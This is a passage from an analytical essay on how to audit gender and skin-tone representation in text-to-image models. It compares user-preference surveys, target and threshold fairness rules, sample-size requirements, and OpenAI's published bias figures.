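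Before seeing those pictures, participants chose the White man 32.4% of the time, and afterwards 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups' changes was close to a medium effect (d = 0.46). Adding up the choices by gender shows that women's share fell from 46.3% to 41.6%. Women are about 56% of US financial managers, according to figures Glickman and Sharot cite. The pictures therefore moved people's choices further from both an even split and the real workforce, so an auditor using either target would object to them.

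These studies support the premise that skewed images affect beliefs, at least briefly. They support the argument for accuracy most directly, because two of the outcomes can be compared with workforce figures. The case for equal shares also needs evidence about people's aspirations or how they treat others. An experiment could compare the effects of images that match the workforce and images with an even gender split, then ask participants about career plans as well as percentages, but none of these studies did so.

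### What users say they want

Richter and colleagues asked people directly which proportions they considered appropriate. They preregistered the study and recruited 719 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first answered 15 questions about proportions in the country. Six covered the gender split among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners", thieves and terrorists. (Participants estimated that 21% of kindergartners were men, so they presumably took the word to mean kindergarten teachers.) The other nine, such as how many people in ten suffer from depression, disguised the purpose of the study and made participants less likely to base their later choice on an earlier answer.

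Each participant then saw 11 generated images of one randomly chosen category. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from none to ten. Half of the participants saw the number of women rise, and half saw it fall. Participants indicated which split they found appropriate, and about 120 people judged each category. The table compares these choices with what the same people believed about the real world. "Majority" means the more common gender in that category.

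| Category (majority) | Same split as believed | Even split | Minority gender made the majority | Smaller majority than believed | Larger majority than believed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (men) | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Firefighter (men) | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 3% |
| Nurse (women) | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Kindergartner (women) | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 5% |
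| Terrorist (men) | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% | 4% |
| Thief (men) | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% | 13% |
| Average | 26% | 5% | 12% | 24% | 27% | 6% |

The last column contains people who believed the real split was even or who named the wrong gender as the majority. The people who wanted a larger majority include the 14% of all participants who wanted to see only the more common gender even though they believed the other was present too. Richter and colleagues suggest that this group wanted to see typical examples of a category rather than its diversity.

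They conclude that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it. The average preferred share differed significantly from 50% in every category and always leaned towards the gender that participants believed to be more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average preference did not differ significantly from the average belief. The pattern was similar for women and men, and for people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. It didn't seem to matter whether people approved of the category or which gender dominated it.

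Support for this view may be higher than the 26% who matched their own belief exactly. Participants had to remember one of 15 earlier answers, and two-thirds of those who wanted a somewhat smaller or larger majority were within 10 percentage points of their stated belief, the smallest possible difference. If their answers differed only because they had forgotten the earlier ones, the share who wanted images to match the world as they perceived it would rise to about 60%.

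However, forgetting can't easily explain the answers about CEOs. Memory errors should go in both directions, but 43% wanted a smaller male majority than they believed exists and only 12% wanted a larger one. The share who wanted fewer male CEOs than they thought there were rises to 64% when it includes those who chose an even split or a female majority. On average, participants believed that 80% of CEOs were men and preferred about 66%, nearly halfway to an even split. For nurses, they believed that 24% were men and preferred about 35%. Both shifts were statistically significant, as was a shift towards an even split for terrorists.

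An average that matches reality can also hide disagreement. For firefighters, 28% of people wanted a smaller male majority than they believed exists, or none, and 37% wanted a larger one. These groups largely cancel out, so the average was close to the believed share, although only 32% chose that share. Across all the categories, people who put the real share of men 10 percentage points higher wanted about 7 points more men in the images. This figure fell to 4.5 points after Richter and colleagues allowed for differences between types of category. It would be 10 if everyone wanted the images to match the share they believed was real, though random errors in the answers would also lower it.

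The evidence against an exact even split is much firmer. Participants could choose one by picking the image with five women and five men, without remembering their earlier answers, but only 5% did. So supporters of the equal-share definition can't claim that it reflects what most of these people want. But many participants, particularly those who judged CEOs, wanted something between perceived reality and equality, so neither target matches their preference.

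Perceived reality can also differ from labour statistics. Participants in Richter and colleagues' survey believed that 20% of CEOs were women and preferred about 34%. That preference is close to the 31% in Gupta and Brown's workforce figures, but only because participants underestimated the number of women. Their preferred share of male nurses, about 35%, is the same as the share GPT Image 1 drew in Gupta and Brown's small test. An auditor using US workforce figures would call that share 22 points too high. A model that matched official statistics could therefore disappoint the users surveyed.

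The study's format may also have affected participants' choices, because they saw ten people at once and could compare the proportions, while someone who asks for "a CEO" often gets one person at a time. All the participants lived in the United States. They weren't asked for their reasons, and some may have wanted accurate information while others may have chosen what looked familiar. Kay and colleagues had already found that people tend to prefer search results that match a job's majority gender.

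Even if everyone preferred the same kind of image, that wouldn't show that developers should provide it. People's beliefs about CEOs come partly from pictures, and the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues suggests that male-dominated pictures make people think a profession is more male. If users then ask for images that match this belief, and developers provide them, the images help to reinforce the belief behind the preference. Richter and colleagues raise the possibility of such feedback loops and say that their results don't settle what is fair. They also suggest that people might change their minds after thinking about the principles behind each option.

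They recommend that developers who depart from users' expectations explain the values behind their choice. The survey gives a practical reason, since users may otherwise mistake a deliberate choice for an error. But developers who follow workforce statistics also make a value judgement, because they put accuracy about the present above equal visibility. They owe users the same explanation.

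## Proposals to declare a target and set a threshold

Some researchers do not take a side in this dispute. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that people can reasonably disagree about the mix of figures a neutral prompt should produce, and that whoever runs a test should declare a target and report how closely the images match it. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that works with any target. They suggest that equal shares may suit a request for a CEO, while a request for German soldiers in 1943 calls for historical accuracy.

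When an auditor declares a target, readers know what the auditor compared the images with, but not whether the model passed. Women were 55% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 5 points from an even split. An auditor who has declared an even split as the target still has to decide whether 5 points is close enough.

### Naming an ideal and setting a pass mark

Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for work that names an ideal and measures how far the images are from it, and "threshold fairness" for work that also says how far the images may be from the ideal and still pass. Most of the fairness studies they reviewed, including DALL-Eval and the papers by Luccioni and Teo, set only a target. Their clearest examples of threshold fairness are *INFELM*, by Jin and colleagues at TikTok, and a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues.

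The two groups are not clearly separated. Smith and colleagues list Naik and Nushi's audit under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another, probably because it has a 5-point band for each occupation but no rule for the model as a whole. They also say that Friedrich and colleagues do not set a cut-off, although the 2023 version of that work treated a female share within 4 points of 50% as fair.

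Smith and colleagues ask for a threshold when somebody claims that a model is fair, that a remedy has worked or that a product is ready for release. A study that only explores how a model behaves, or compares several models, can report distances without one. But without a threshold, a developer who cuts a parity gap from 40 points to 30 can claim that the model is now fair. Smith and colleagues want auditors who make such claims to set the criterion before they see the results, allow for errors in sampling and labelling, and justify the target itself.

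### Two kinds of pass rule

The bias score in *INFELM* adds up the distance between each group's share and its target share, then divides by the largest total possible. For two genders and an even target split, the score is twice the parity gap, so it runs from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues note that the target could come from official statistics, but they assume equal shares and don't explain why.

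They pass a model if each group's share is within 20% of its target. For gender, 20% of one half is 10 points, so any female share from 40% to 60% passes, which corresponds to a bias score of up to 0.2. They generated 100 images for each prompt with nine models, and every model failed on gender. DALL-E 3 came closest to passing, with a score of 0.360, equivalent to an 18-point parity gap. The average score was 0.639, and Realistic Vision 6.0 had the worst, at 0.871.

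Jin and colleagues took the 20% from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use to look for hiring discrimination. They describe two groups as substantially different under the rule if the ratio of their counts is below four-fifths. But 40 women to 60 men is a ratio of two-thirds, which fails that test. A strict version would pass only female shares from about 44% to 56%. The choice didn't affect the results here because every model fell outside even the looser band, but it could for a model closer to an even split.

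The same 20% margin is much stricter with a workforce target. If the target for pilots is 9% women, the share of women must be within 1.8 points of it, between 7.2% and 10.8%. Changing the target therefore changes the threshold in percentage points, even if the auditor keeps the 20%.

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that Smith and colleagues cite, proposes a limit on how long any group can be absent from the images, rather than a target share. The idea comes from software verification, where engineers specify events that must keep recurring. With a limit of 10, each gender has to appear at least once in every 10 consecutive images of the kind being tested.

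They prove how uneven the long-run shares can be under such a rule. For k groups with the same limit β,

largest difference between two groups' shares ≤ 1 − k/β

With two genders and a limit of 10, the shares of women and men can differ by up to 80 points, so a model that draws 10% women and 90% men can pass. Only a limit of 2, which forces women and men to alternate, guarantees an even split. The rule in effect sets a minimum share for each gender. It could require a model to draw some female pilots without requiring that half of all pilots be women.

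Cheng and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 and on GLM-4, a Chinese system, using sequences of at least 40 images. For a successful business leader, both genders reappeared within about five images. A random sequence of 40 images with equal chances of each gender typically contains a run of five or six of the same gender, so the business leaders were probably close to balanced. For a poor person, women appeared much less often, so the limit would have had to be between 13 and 20 images.

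A model can break this kind of rule by chance. Suppose women make up 9% of the pilots a model draws, with each image independent of the others. Any 12 consecutive images have about a 32% chance of showing only men, so the model would soon break a limit of 12 even though women's average share is above one in 12. Cheng and colleagues therefore enforce the rule as well as check it. Their software counts down to each group's deadline and adds an instruction to the prompt only when a deadline is near. If the image model follows the instruction, every group appears by its deadline and most prompts stay as the user wrote them.

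### How many images a threshold needs

Suppose an auditor declares an even split as the target, sets a threshold of 5 percentage points, generates 100 images and passes the model if 45 to 55 of the figures are women. A model that draws women and men with equal probability would fail this test about 27% of the time. One that draws 60% women would pass about 18% of the time.

If 50 of the 100 figures are women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. This is wider than the 45% to 55% band, so the result can't show whether the true share is within the band. No count of women in 100 images can put the whole interval inside the band. An auditor can establish a clear failure, but only with 65 or more women, or 35 or fewer.

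A sample of 384 images reduces the margin of error to 5 points, but the interval fits inside the band only if the observed split is almost exactly even. The auditor needs far more images to give a perfectly balanced model a reasonable chance of passing. The last column below gives the approximate number needed for such a model's interval to have an 80% chance of falling entirely inside the band.

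| Threshold around 50% | Images for a margin of error equal to the threshold | Images for a balanced model to pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 260 |
| 5 points | 384 | 1,050 |
| 4 points | 600 | 1,640 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 6,570 |

These figures are for one prompt and a true share of exactly 50%. If the true share is 52%, still well within a 5-point threshold, the auditor needs about 2,200 images. Testing more prompts also requires more images. If a model has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 occupations, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all of them. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need about 2,000 images per occupation, or 40,000 in total. Gupta and Brown used only 100 per occupation and model, but Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images for one study, so a large company can afford 40,000.

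Work on related problems suggests similar sample sizes. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), which tests collections of face images, found that its test for equal representation seemed to stabilize at about 1,000 images.

Small samples also inflate any score that ignores the direction of a gap. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem while testing whether a faster version of an image model keeps the slower version's colour tendencies for objects. In simulations, the researchers drew 64 labels for each model from identical distributions. The measured distance should have been zero, but it averaged 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a test based on it reported a difference 98% of the time. They reduced false alarms to about 5% by using half of the images to find the direction of each difference and the other half to measure its size. The inflation is smaller with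 two genders than with 11 colours, but with 100 images it still adds about 4 points to a balanced model's parity gap, which is most of a 5-point threshold.

Generating more images does not reduce the error from mislabelling. At the error rates Lyu and colleagues measured, uncorrected FairFace labels would put a balanced model at the edge of a 5-point band.

The auditor also has to decide how to treat an inconclusive result. If a model passes unless the evidence shows it is outside the band, a small sample helps the developer. With 20 images and a 5-point threshold, a model that produced 14 women and 6 men would still pass. Requiring the whole interval to be inside the band gives the developer a reason to generate more images. This second rule seems better for a claim that a product is fair, since the developer is making the claim and can most easily pay for the test.

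### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis built a system that generates images to match a target the user chooses, such as equal shares or the make-up of an occupation in the United States. If the target depends on statistics, the language model GPT-4o looks for them and returns proportions with sources and a confidence score. For a prompt such as "a happy person", which has no such statistics, the system uses a preset target of equal shares, which the user can change.

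The system then divides the images among more specific prompts. With a target of 74% women and a budget of 50 teachers, it would ask for 37 women and 13 men. Afterwards, software classifies the figures and the system calculates

alignment error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²

where q is the target share for each of the K groups and p is the observed share. A lower score means a closer match.

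The error depends heavily on the declared target. Women made up 55% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which gives an error of 0.005 against an even split and 0.072, about 14 times as large, against the workforce's gender split. Squaring also penalises large gaps disproportionately. With two genders, a 10-point gap scores 0.02 and a 20-point gap scores 0.08.

Nizam and Davis ran their main tests on skin tone. In each condition, they generated 50 headshots for each of 30 occupations and sorted the people shown into light, medium and dark groups. The table shows the average error relative to equal shares of the three groups.

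| Model | Error with the ordinary prompt | Error with the system aiming for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

On Realistic Vision, Fair Diffusion reduced the error to 0.086, while two other remedies, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, raised it to 0.378 and 0.335. Both overshot by producing mostly dark-skinned figures. Nizam and Davis suggest that image models respond strongly to a request for dark skin and weakly to one for light skin, because captions seldom mention light skin.

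The results are good evidence that the system can produce a more even mix of skin tones, but they hardly test choosing between targets. Labour statistics classify workers by race and ethnicity, which don't correspond neatly to skin tone, so Nizam and Davis didn't calculate an alignment error for targets based on workforce figures. When they moved the target away from equal shares, they could only check that skin tones shifted in the expected direction. Gender would be a better test, because an auditor can compare the perceived gender of the figures directly with women's share of an occupation. The paper includes gender only as a demonstration in an appendix, with an even split as the target.

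The error also doesn't measure how the figures look, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that they didn't check whether the added descriptions changed clothing, expressions or settings. A low error doesn't show that the target was a good one, either. In a stress test, they declared a target in which 80% of the figures were Black, and 86% of the images then fell into the darkest skin type. Nizam and Davis point out the risk that a user could just as easily use the system to exclude a group.

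Nizam and Davis also made some value judgements when they designed the system. They could have used arrest statistics to set the target for "a person suspected of a crime", but they chose equal shares because those statistics partly reflect how the police behave. Many people would agree with that decision, but it shows that a system open to any target still needs somebody to choose its defaults.

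### Targets for several groups at once

A model can meet separate targets for gender and age but miss a target for the two combined. Suppose the targets are 50% women and 50% young people, and half of the CEOs the model draws are young women and half are older men. Both gaps are zero. But if the target for each of the four combinations of gender and age is 25%, young women exceed theirs by 25 points and older women don't appear.

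Jung and colleagues designed their measure to detect a single badly represented group that an average could hide. The auditor chooses a reference set and a collection of groups, which can include combinations such as older women. The score depends on the largest difference between the images and the reference across those groups. In their tests on a set of occupations, Fair Diffusion reduced the score for gender alone from 1.18 to 0.27, but the score for gender, age and race together fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

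They also scored the same images against two references. The images came from a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose six original programmers were women. One reference was an even split between women and men, and the other was the top 100 Google Images results, most of which showed women.

| Images | Score against an even split | Score against Google Images |
|---|---|---|
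| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Fair Diffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Fair Diffusion almost meets the first target but misses the second by a wide margin. Jung and colleagues describe the second as the historically accurate, women-only distribution, but the search results can't all have shown women, because a nearly even split would then have scored about 0.5 or more, not 0.32. A model that accurately drew only women would have lost points for leaving out the men in the search results. Publishing the reference lets readers notice such a problem but doesn't prevent it.

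Measuring more groups also calls for more images, since each added group makes it more likely that a large gap will arise by luck. Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each experiment. They cite a case in which 27 attributes produced more than 7 billion combinations, far too many to measure, and suggest defining groups by only a few attributes at a time. They don't say what score should count as a pass.

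### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the tests OpenAI ran before releasing its image generator in March 2025, including tests for bias. The bias prompts described either one person, such as "a doctor", or a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt to see whether both genders appeared, and used entropy to measure how even the split was.

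| Prompts | Model | Men | Women | Entropy | Prompts that produced both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| One person | GPT-4o | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Group | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Group | GPT-4o | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

Results for individual prompts were more lopsided than the overall shares. A 79% to 21% split has an entropy of 0.74, so the entropy of 0.27 must be an average over separate prompts. A single prompt's images have an entropy of 0.27 when about 5% of the figures have the less common gender. For 54% of the one-person prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender.

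OpenAI writes that the data don't imply a single "correct" balance, but says it will measure progress by increases in entropy and in the share of prompts that produce both genders. Entropy is highest at an even split, so in practice moving towards equal shares counts as progress. If a model matched the US workforce, in which 9% of pilots are women, a set of 20 pilot images would show only men about 15% of the time. Raising women's share to 50% would count as an improvement by OpenAI's measures.

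In the same section, OpenAI says it eventually wants images to reflect the user's location, which sounds closer to a real-world target. For pilots, the two aims conflict, and OpenAI doesn't say which has priority or set a pass mark for either. It does specify a definite answer for historical prompts such as "the founding fathers", where it expects no variation. GPT-4o's images matched the expected characteristics 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

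OpenAI's cards for two later generators, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), give no demographic figures. They mainly report how well the products block images that break OpenAI's rules, such as sexual or violent ones. OpenAI may still test for gender bias internally, but these cards don't show whether women's 21% share has risen since 2025.

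OpenAI uses decision rules and statistical tests for other risks. In the Images 2.5 card, it marks which changes in safety results since the previous version are statistically significant, and judges whether the models cross its "High" thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. The company would therefore be familiar with the kind of rule that Smith and colleagues want for fairness claims. Choosing the target will probably be harder, because people largely agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a weapon but disagree about how many of the pilots in its images should be women.

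### Whether developers would pick a target they can pass

One objection to declared targets is that developers will declare whichever one their model already meets. For example, 55% of the teachers and 2% of the pilots that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates are women. With a threshold of 10 percentage points and no allowance for sampling error, the teachers pass against an even split and the pilots pass against the workforce figure of 9%. A developer who chose the target separately for each occupation could report two passes. If the same target applied to both occupations, the model would fail one of them, since its teachers are 19 points from the workforce figure and its pilots are 48 points from an even split.

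Developers could also choose prompts that produce a smaller gap. If the declared target were an even split, an audit of GPT Image 1.5 would find a gap of about 14 points using only the prompt "a person", but 49 using only "a human being".

Nizam and Davis reply that an explicit target gives critics something to dispute. An undeclared target has the same effect on the result, but readers may not notice that anyone chose it. Someone who sees that a developer used an even split for teachers and workforce figures for pilots can ask why, and an answer that fits only the developer's own results will not be very convincing.

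This reply works only if critics can compare the same images with a different target. To do that, they need the exact prompts, the number of images, the labelling method and the female share for each prompt. A statement such as "our model is within 10 points of its target" doesn't give them enough information. Neither do the averages in OpenAI's 2025 card, because a reader can't separate the result for doctors from the others.

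Fixing the target and threshold before the test, as Smith and colleagues recommend, would make it harder to choose them to suit the results. But a developer can test the model privately first, then announce a target it knows the model will meet. An outside auditor, a customer or a regulator could prevent this by setting the target and threshold instead, though they would still have to defend their choice. A developer that sets its own could at least apply one principle to all occupations, such as matching the workforce wherever official figures exist. It could also publish the model's gap from both its own target and the rival one, while still arguing for its own.
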